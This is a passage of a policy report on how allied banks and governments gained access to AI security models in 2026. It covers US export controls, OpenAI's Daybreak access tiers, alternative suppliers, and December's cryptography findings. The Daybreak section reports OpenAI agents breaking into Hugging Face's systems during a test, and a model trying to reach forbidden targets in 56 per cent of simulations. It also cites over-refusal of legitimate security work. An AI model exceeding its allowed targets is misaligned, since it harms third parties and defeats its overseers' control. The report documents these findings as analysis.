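On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his letter, he attributed the decision to a new assessment of the risk of diversion and to commitments from Anthropic. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the company agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks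 these commitments or if circumstances change.

"Circumstances" could mean almost anything, including a new finding about a model, even if its maker has kept every promise. An allied bank that relies on Mythos therefore depends on an agreement it did not sign and cannot enforce.

Anthropic published a fuller list of its own. It offered designated government bodies earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and technical staff to help test them. It promised to notify officials quickly of serious ways around the safeguards and to provide computing power for government research. It also said it would join the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that became Gold Eagle. Trump's executive order had made early government access voluntary, but a developer whose main product has just been switched off for 18 days will find it harder to decline.

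The company also trained a new filter for Fable 5, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think this of the old safeguards, their assessment weakens the reason for the order.

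Developers and officials had no common way to judge how serious such a finding was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a finding on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have discussed the finding's severity more precisely on 12 June than by calling it "narrow" or "grave".

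### After the order

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated access with the US government, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model. ENISA got access 72 days after the controls ended, so the order explains only part of its delay.

Few changes in allied policy clearly resulted from the order. Britain had already set up its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and Carney had launched Canada's $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, eight days before Lutnick's letter. The order strengthened the case for both programmes but left neither country with a substitute for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* judged that no British model came close to either and that the gap would not close quickly. The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, urged European states to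 treat their dependence on foreign technology as a priority in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commission's most immediate response was to intensify its talks with Anthropic, and it had also begun negotiating with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Britain had less early access to new models later in the year. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. Similar American organisations did get to test it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The June settlement may have contributed, since Anthropic had promised the US government expanded early access and had made no comparable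 public promise to Britain.

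## OpenAI's offer to Europe, and other suppliers

In May 2026, while the European Commission was making little progress with Anthropic, OpenAI offered the EU its models for finding and fixing software flaws. This gave European banks and governments that could not get Mythos another American company to ask. Organisations could apply to use OpenAI's models without waiting for an invitation.

### What each level of access unlocks

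Three weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan for "democratizing" AI-powered cyber defence. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI checks who a user is and then relaxes the model's safeguards to suit the work. The Decoder described three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal restrictions, and verified defenders could use the same model with looser filters. A small group protecting critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused far fewer requests, for authorised test attacks.

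One of OpenAI's examples involves a published flaw in React, software that many developers use to build websites. The default GPT-5.5 did not write an exploit for it. It either flagged the chat as risky and linked to the verification page, or offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. The scanner is enough for a bank that only needs to know which servers to patch. A bank that can't patch for a week might also want the exploit, to check that its temporary filter blocks the attack.

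These levels are now part of Daybreak, a wider initiative that combines the models with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) named the two verified levels Blue and Red.

| Level | Models | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | General models with full safeguards | Ordinary coding and basic security help |
| Daybreak Blue | General models with looser filters | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking patches |
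| Daybreak Red | Models trained for security work | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks |

Blue and Red differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI tested how often its models would answer requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model at the time, answered 95 per cent of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5 per cent by default and only 2 per cent under Blue. Blue removes the outer filters, but the model itself still refuses most requests. OpenAI counted every answer, whether or not it worked.

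A bank that wants to search its own payment software mostly needs Blue. Red matters more to specialists who have to prove that an attacker could use a flaw. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol in one of OpenAI's tests of finding new flaws but worse in another, which also scored the written reports. OpenAI thinks the model's reports were sometimes too short.

### Applying instead of waiting for an invitation

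Applicants to Daybreak must verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since 1 September, individuals have needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Under the programme's earlier rules, organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

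Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by how many people an attack on their software could harm, while OpenAI asks who the applicant is and whether the work is authorised. A medium-sized Portuguese bank could easily meet OpenAI's criteria even though it would not meet Anthropic's. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI had approved 2,000 "organizations and workspaces" by early September. That is about ten times the number of members Glasswing had in June, although one company may have several workspaces.

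A larger programme also gives intruders more accounts to steal, and checking users' identities does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a hacking test. In a later simulation based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI advises Daybreak users to keep the models away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. A bank can follow that advice by testing a copy of its payment system.

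CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called the programme more open than Anthropic's "but still carefully gated". The difference was greatest in the spring and has shrunk since Anthropic introduced its own application form in October. OpenAI also reverts to choosing users itself when it considers a new model especially dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that the company first gave Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of "alpha testers" that included the US government, and declined to name the organisations in the group.

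### The letter to Brussels

George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and the EU's member states in May. He promised an "EU Cyber Action Plan" that would give trusted organisations access to defensive tools, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. He said the plan aimed to protect Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure. IAPP reported that OpenAI had begun contacting national governments.

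The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May but wanted access for a narrower purpose. Its spokesman said access would help it monitor the model's deployment and deal with "certain security concerns" (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5*, 2026). OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026). Like AISI's tests, such a review would not repair any bank's software, so banks and national agencies still needed their own access.

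OpenAI had a political reason to make a generous offer, as well as a chance to win customers from Anthropic. The Commission was considering whether to place ChatGPT under the EU's strictest rules for search engines, and *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* (Chandler, 2026) suggested that the offer was partly an attempt to improve relations. These motives are a reason to check who actually received the model, though they don't make it less useful to a bank.

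### Who took it up

Companies were the clearest early takers. Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish telecoms group Telefónica, the British security firm Sophos, the German investment platform Scalable Capital, BBVA, one of Spain's largest banks, and dozens of others had used GPT-5.5 by 19 May, according to Chandler. Using GPT-5.5 does not mean having access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which may be why a July report still described euro-area banks as having no access to restricted models.

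| European user | Access to OpenAI's models | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| BBVA, Scalable Capital and other companies | GPT-5.5 by 19 May | Level of access not public |
| Nine British financial institutions | Offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May | Vetted defenders only |
| The Commission's AI Office | Offer of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber in May | Reviewing the models |
| ENISA | Several models, including GPT-6 Astra by September | For ENISA, not for banks or national agencies |
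| Ukraine's government | Offer of Daybreak in September | Defending civilian infrastructure |
| NATO's communications agency | Advanced security models by November | Protecting allied networks |

It is harder to tell which national governments in the EU have access. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) stated in July that the company had worked with "EU and national cyber agencies" since early May, but named none of them. Agencies may have good reasons not to disclose their tools, but without names, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reached most member states or only two or three.

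NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens to attack its simulated company network, so NATO's busiest month used enough tokens for about 3,000 such attempts. This is far more than an agency would need to try out a model. The figure doesn't show how many flaws NATO found or fixed. Because NATO includes the United States, the figure is also weak evidence of how easily a purely European body could get the same service.

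A bank can also get help without joining Daybreak, through the security and consulting firms that OpenAI admits as partners. These firms, which include France's Capgemini and Britain's NCC Group, can use Blue or Red on a customer's systems. The partner keeps access to the model, while the customer receives the findings and help with repairs, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This suits a small bank that lacks the staff to run a model and the time to check its output, provided it can afford the consultants.

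OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, a project that finds and patches flaws in open-source software. By November it had produced 1,885 findings in 65 projects, and maintainers had accepted 458 patches, or 24 for every 100 findings (OpenAI's *Daybreak*). The comparable figure for Anthropic was about 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported. The two companies count differently and search different projects, but it probably helps that experts on OpenAI's project check the models' findings and test patches before maintainers see them.

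### GPT-6 in December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a few organisations in Daybreak got the model first and that paying customers were due to follow within days.

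ENISA had Astra, OpenAI's newest model, before it received Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose arrival the Commission announced on 10 September. It therefore waited at most a week for Astra, compared with three months for Mythos 5. ENISA may not have had the version of Astra with the loosest safeguards, but the difference in waiting times is still the best evidence that OpenAI's offer to Europe was real.

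A European bank can now buy Astra with its normal safeguards or apply for Daybreak. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes the model as built to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI directs applicants to Daybreak (*GPT‑6 Cyber*), and a bank would presumably need the Red level, since OpenAI reserves its specially trained models for it.

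The normal safeguards can interrupt legitimate work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the model to block more legitimate security work at launch than the company ultimately wanted. A separate monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. In ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review a paused task, but a task started by a bank's own software stops, so an overnight search of old code could end hours before staff notice.

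American organisations get better terms. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, mostly as subsidised access, to organisations with limited security resources. The scheme started in the United States, where community and regional banks are among those with priority, and OpenAI said in September that it would extend it to partner countries within weeks. A week later it promised Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified US government body, including county offices. A ministry in Lisbon has to apply, without any guarantee of approval, and may pay the full price. OpenAI does make special arrangements with individual foreign governments, and by the end of September it had also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's.

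### Two suppliers under one government

Having a second supplier made a large difference for most defensive work. By mid-May BBVA could use a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, while European banks were still waiting for access from Anthropic. On AISI's expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Chandler. AISI had earlier reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview. The 4.4-point gap between its two scores for that model is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models, so neither model has a clear lead.

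Having a second supplier mattered most in June. On the 22nd, while the US export order had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and expanded Daybreak (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). Approved European users could continue searching for flaws with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Competition may also have helped change Anthropic's mind. The Commission publicly compared OpenAI, which was "proactively offering" access, with Anthropic, which wasn't, and about three weeks later Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. Many others were also pressing Anthropic, so the timing is only weak evidence that competition influenced the decision.

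Four days after that release, the US government showed that it could limit OpenAI too. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that the US government had approved each of them. Income Magazine's *OpenAI amână lansarea publică a GPT-5.6 la cererea guvernului SUA*, citing Reuters, made the weaker claim that OpenAI had told the authorities who the partners were. OpenAI said such restrictions should not become the norm. It released the model to the public on 9 July, after what Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described as a review by the Trump administration.

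From 26 to 30 June, a European bank that was on neither approved list could not use the newest model from either company. It lost little, because older models remained available and the overlap lasted only five days. But OpenAI held its model back when officials asked, even though it had no dispute with the Pentagon and had received no export order. Signing up with both companies therefore protects a bank if Washington has a dispute with one of them, but not if a policy covers both.

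As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in any month each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is also a 5 per cent chance that a US order stops all American suppliers at once.

| Suppliers a bank can use | Chance that none is available (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| One American | 14.5% |
| Two American | 6.0% |
| Three American | 5.1% |
| Two American and one European | 0.6% |

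Adding a second American supplier removes more than half of the risk, but adding a third hardly reduces it further. Japan's megabanks, which have offers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are in the third row. Adding a European supplier reduces the risk far more, if its model is good enough to do the work.

### Mistral's model for banks

The French developer Mistral has been working on a model for European banks. Its main attraction is legal, because Washington could not as easily cut off a French company's service with a licence requirement like the one it imposed on Anthropic, especially if the bank ran the model on its own computers. The bank could also search its private code without sending it to an American company. Some dependence on the United States would remain, since AI developers rely heavily on American chips, but a limit on new chips does not stop a model that is already running.

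Mistral's model also has to find flaws that matter. Public American models have set a high standard, and a bank in Milan can already use them most of the time. If Mistral's model is somewhat weaker, the bank might still want it as a reserve, or for tasks that need less skill, such as sorting findings and drafting repairs. If it is much weaker, it may miss serious flaws, and the bank may wrongly conclude that its code is safe. The bank could easily compare the models by giving each an old version of a program whose flaws it has since fixed and counting how many each finds.

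British and Japanese banks that used a French supplier would still depend on foreign decisions, made in Paris and Brussels instead of Washington. However, having suppliers under two governments is safer than having them all under one.

### A model that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models go further, because a user who has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the developer or its government later decides. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

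Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent, so more than four-fifths of the improvement remained. This fits what Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning. Removing a model's understanding of software, as well as descriptions of attacks, would make it worse at repairing software.

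This is mostly good for a bank, which can run Kimi on computers with no internet connection, making it much harder for a hidden fault in the model to do damage. But the bank needs expensive hardware and people who can check the results, so a small bank would probably have to share the model with others or pay a supplier to run it. Weaker models are still useful. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already successfully patching flaws with models less sophisticated than Mythos (IAPP).

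Attackers get the same model on the same day, and no company checks their identity, monitors their use or can close their accounts. They can also train it further on real exploits and try to restore what Moonshot removed. In November, Britain's NCSC was already seeing criminals use cheap open models, though only against known flaws. An open-weight model is therefore a dependable tool for a bank, but it doesn't provide a head start over attackers, which was the main benefit of early access to Mythos.

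A bank can still get ahead by preparing. If it has already set up a way to run downloaded models, listed its most important programs and assigned engineers to fix flaws, it can begin searching for vulnerabilities on the day a new model appears. A criminal group with the same model may start that day too, but it usually doesn't have the bank's private source code.

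## Passing warnings between allies: the cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, separately testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them, and banks rely on it for almost every payment. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

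The models were unreleased, so this time allied governments and banks could hope at most for the finding itself, or a warning clear enough to act on, rather than access to a product.

### A weakness in the mathematics

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check that the server belongs to the bank. This works only while the underlying mathematical problem, such as factoring, remains too hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover sufficiently large primes from their product. A much faster method would weaken every program that relies on the problem, even if the program was written carefully.

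The OpenSSL flaw reported in April was a mistake in one program, so its maintainers could repair it. When the weakness is in an algorithm's mathematics, maintainers cannot repair it, and users have to move to a different algorithm that both ends of every connection support.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a family of newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, which could solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. The US standards institute, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and anyone can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that these standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The standards were therefore available to allied banks more than two years before the banks heard of the weaknesses, but the banks still can't tell which of their systems to change first.

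Changing encryption everywhere it is used takes years. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), encryption is built into almost every app, network and device, and owners cannot update some older equipment. A bank might have to replace some of its card readers or cash machines.

Outsiders can't easily judge how dangerous the weaknesses are. The companies wrote that they were not an immediate threat to the public, which Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent. But both companies, which know the details, moved up the change of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, which suggests they may not consider the danger remote. They may also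 have wanted to follow their own advice to others, and AI companies are unusually attractive targets for foreign spies.

Unrelated research made the warnings harder to follow. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the cryptography meant to replace today's. Two days later the NSA warned about discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", without explaining what they were, and readers could easily conclude that the replacement was broken. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the research and the discoveries were "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

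The November research still matters for planning. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warned that cryptography was developing faster than people were used to. An "agile" system lets its owner swap one algorithm for another through an update. A bank that builds the new algorithms permanently into its equipment may have to repeat the whole migration.

### An urgent warning and a calm one

In its warning of 2 December, the NSA urged the owners and operators of national security systems, the most sensitive US government networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. They were already working towards a deadline of 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). But the NSA and two other US agencies also said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and ...". *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie,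 2026) presented the two messages as the NSA disagreeing with the rest of the government.

The two messages can both be right, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. In September, *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that this "harvest now, decrypt later" method was a leading concern for security agencies.

The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years a change of cryptography will take, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed if

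*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a bank supervisor's files on weak banks must stay secret for ten years, and attackers will be able to break the old algorithm in twelve. If the supervisor needs five years to change its systems, a file it sends at the end of the fourth year must stay secret until the end of year 14, two years after attackers can read it. Attackers will be able to read every file sent in the last three of those five years before its ten years of secrecy are over. If the change takes only one year, all the files will stay secret for the full ten years.

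Payment instructions are different, because most of them need cryptography mainly to prove they are genuine. An attacker gains nothing until they can forge a signature, so *x* is close to zero and the bank is safe if it finishes within twelve years. Secrets on the most sensitive US networks may have to last for decades, so the NSA has good reason to sound more urgent than an agency addressing the public.

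Neither message gave any idea of *z*. Karl Holmqvist, who runs the Canadian security firm Lastwall, compared the task to the rush to repair computers before the year 2000, except that this time nobody knows the deadline (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely (2026), in *Fears over AI’s threat to encryption spark a race*).

### Who was told

Britain is the only ally known to have received more than the public warnings. Whitehouse said on 3 December that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it was "new" and "valid", but would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment the same day, according to The News International's *Britain says AI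 advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, also responded within a day. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reported that it recommended companies and public bodies switch quickly and consistently to quantum-safe cryptography. Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) noted that the NSA had already made a similar appeal, so the BSI may have acted on public information alone. The Canadian guidance followed on 5 December and was more tentative than Whitehouse. It described research that "could affect" some types of cryptography and did not mention a briefing, though Canada's agency may have known more than it published.

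| Recipient | What it is known to have received | When | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Reports of the weaknesses | "Promptly" after discovery, dates secret | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Britain's NCSC | A classified briefing | By 3 December | Its US partner |
| Canada's and Germany's cyber agencies | The public warnings, possibly more | From 2 December | US agencies |
| Central banks, supervisors and commercial banks | The public warnings | From 2 December | US agencies, then their own cyber agencies and the companies |

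It isn't publicly known whether any central bank or commercial bank received a private briefing. Six other American technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) joined Anthropic and OpenAI in calling on everyone to change their encryption as soon as possible, in what BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) called a rare joint statement. These companies run much of the computing that banks rent, so their customers will benefit if the companies act quickly. Their support does not show that they knew which algorithms were weak.

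Allies learned of the finding in a different order from the one in which their banks got Mythos, so good relations with one part of the US government evidently don't guarantee help from another. Japan's megabanks got the model before Britain's large lenders because Japan's finance minister had obtained a promise from the US Treasury. Britain got the cryptographic finding through its intelligence agencies, but Japan does not belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

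The case for telling very few people is strong. A hint about an ordinary flaw helps attackers until users install the patch, which may take days or weeks. Naming a weak algorithm would show every hostile state with a capable model where to look, and most of the world would need years to stop using it. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said that the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security", but that reassurance depends partly on the details staying secret.

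But two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, so a third developer may find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that labs outside the United States were also doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The longer the weaknesses stay secret, the more likely it is that a hostile state knows about some that allied central banks don't. The US government could tell a few people with security clearance at each central bank which algorithm to replace first, which would reduce this risk without publishing anything.

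Without that information, banks have to work from general timetables. Britain asks organisations to change their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while Canada asks for the same by 2031 and the remaining systems by 2035. Neither country brought its dates forward, although NCSC advised urgent action and Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". The British date is about three and a half years later than Anthropic and OpenAI's own. Banks have far more old equipment than AI companies and probably couldn't move as fast everywhere, but they could for connections that carry long-lived secrets over the internet. Whitehouse said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, much of which reaches users through automatic updates.

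### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

A government that learns of an unpatched flaw can warn the people at risk or use the flaw for spying, but it usually can't do both for long. The United States decides between them through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat, and a board of about ten agencies reviews it. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it is to intelligence agencies and the police, and how companies and foreign partners would be affected if it came out that the government had kept the flaw secret.

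The Treasury has a seat on the board and can speak for American banks, but no allied central bank has one. The rules allow the board to keep a flaw from the public while secretly telling allied governments about it. The board can also advise users on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw. Both options resemble what happened in December, but it isn't publicly known whether the US government used this process for the cryptographic findings.

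US intelligence officials have reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. They have released no other figure on the results, including how many flaws it kept secret. AI models now find thousands of flaws, which would be too many for a board that discusses each one individually.

Britain's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, which GCHQ described in 2018, starts from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees it. But the process exempts flaws shared by a partner country that has already assessed them under a similar process. If that exemption applied in December, the decision to keep the algorithms secret remained with the US government even after Britain knew about them. This would fit Whitehouse's remark that the questions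 were for the NSA.

Australia and Canada have published their own principles. The EU has no common process because national security is each member state's responsibility.

A developer that reports a flaw to a government before telling users therefore gives that government a choice. Anthropic and OpenAI pressed US officials to move "responsibly and quickly", and the public warning followed. Coordinated disclosure avoids some of this conflict because the finder reports to a maker who wants to repair the flaw. For the cryptographic weaknesses, there was no single maker to report to, and probably only a government could begin organising a replacement across the whole economy.

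### Channels between cyber agencies and between financial authorities

The Five Eyes cyber agencies share classified findings with each other and often publish joint advisories on current attacks. The agencies are the NSA and CISA in the United States, Britain's NCSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the Australian Signals Directorate and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. Secure links and vetted staff allow them to share a secret within hours, but the agency that owns it may wait much longer to share it. Outsiders cannot tell how long Britain waited for the cryptographic finding, because the date of discovery is secret.

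The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 public warnings in a year, an 80 per cent rise, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). That is about 12 a day. The agency called AI an "unprecedented" threat because foreign governments and criminals were using it to find weaknesses faster. For a small bank that receives many such warnings, knowing which ones apply to its own systems is more useful than receiving more of them.

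The G7 Cyber Expert Group, chaired by the US Treasury and the Bank of England, brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the seven countries and the EU. Its members have practised responding to a cyberattack that hits several countries' banks at once. In a real attack, they could share information and agree on what to tell the public within hours or days, but the group's published work takes months. In January 2026 it published a roadmap for moving the financial sector to post-quantum cryptography, with 2035 as the overall target. The target was based on the assumption that the danger would come from quantum computers, and the December findings are a reason to reconsider it.

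The group could give central banks outside the Five Eyes a way to learn more. Japan, Germany, France and Italy all belong to it, and both its chairs come from countries that know about the weaknesses. But the NSA would have to agree to release the information, and the recipients would need staff cleared to receive it. The G7 finance ministers' talks about Mythos in May produced nothing that specific.

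The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has a much broader membership, with authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions as well as EU institutions. China and Russia are members, so no government would use it to share an unpatched flaw. It is useful for slower work, such as the common format it published in 2025 for reporting operational incidents, including cyberattacks. The format lets a bank active in several countries describe an attack the same way in each. This makes reports easier to compare after an attack, but provides no warning beforehand.

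In 2024, on the ESRB's recommendation, the three European Supervisory Authorities began setting up a "systemic cyber incident coordination framework" for crises within the EU. It connects EU and national financial authorities with each other and with bodies such as ENISA. Under DORA, the EU law on banks' computer systems, a bank must send its supervisor a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If several banks report the same failure, authorities can use the framework to decide together how to respond.

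The framework would help if a shared flaw stopped payments in five countries, because it lets supervisors share information about an emergency. It is less suited to December's problem, since no bank had suffered an incident and supervisors had no details of the weaknesses to exchange. It also does not give banks findings or a model.

### Banks warning each other

FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a US-based industry body with about 5,000 member firms in more than 75 countries. If criminals attack a member bank in Singapore, it can warn other members before the same group reaches London, by sending them the addresses and malicious files the attackers used. Members label each message with a colour that limits how far recipients can pass it on, from red, which only the people addressed may see, to clear, which anyone may publish. FS-ISAC runs a separate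 forum for central banks and supervisors.

This is the quickest way to spread a warning among banks, and it doesn't depend on their governments' alliances. A member can also report a flaw in software that other banks use. But members share by choice, and the bank that knows most about a flaw may have the most to lose by admitting it. Confidentiality terms can also prevent sharing. After Anthropic loosened Project Glasswing's terms in May, an American bank could warn a Spanish one about a flaw in a product they both used, if the maker agreed or the bank was otherwise free to disclose it.

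FS-ISAC couldn't have done the same with the cryptographic findings, because none of its members is known to have the secret information. It can still help them move to the new standards, for example by comparing which suppliers support those standards.

### A common number for each flaw

Agencies in different countries can't coordinate repairs if they call the same flaw by different names. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) prevents this by giving each publicly disclosed flaw a number, such as CVE-2026-45447 for the one in OpenSSL. Hundreds of authorised organisations, including software makers and cyber agencies, assign the numbers. They can reserve a number while a flaw is still secret and publish the record once the flaw is public. A bank in Osaka can use the number to match an American warning with a Japanese supplier's patch and the result of its own scan.

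The programme is global but depends on US government money. The American non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to lapse, and CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the programme's board set up a foundation to find more varied funding. The programme was still publishing records in June 2026, when the OpenSSL flaw became public. During a long interruption, software makers and agencies would soon have struggled to tell whether two warnings were about the same flaw, though no flaws would have been hidden.

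AI adds to the CVE programme's work. The programme published about 48,000 records in 2025. By early November 2026, Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers alone exceeded a tenth of that number. Many of those reports will never get a CVE number, but somebody has to decide which ones should.

ENISA launched a European vulnerability database in May 2025. It gives flaws European numbers and combines information from national response teams, software makers and other databases. Anyone can read it, and it shows separately which flaws are critical and which ones attackers are using. It would be a useful reserve if American funding for the CVE programme stopped, but it would also lose its largest source, because much of its content comes from that programme. ENISA and other European bodies can assign CVE numbers themselves, which would help them keep a replacement going.

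Both databases mostly describe flaws that are already public. A bank can use them to find out what to patch, but they give it no head start over attackers, who can read the same entries.

### Twenty-four hours to report an exploited flaw

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting the products' security. The requirement covers most hardware and software on the EU market, including products from American companies and products that went on sale before that date.

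| Report on an exploited flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation |
| Fuller notification, with any protective measures | 72 hours after it learns of the exploitation |
| Final report | 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available |

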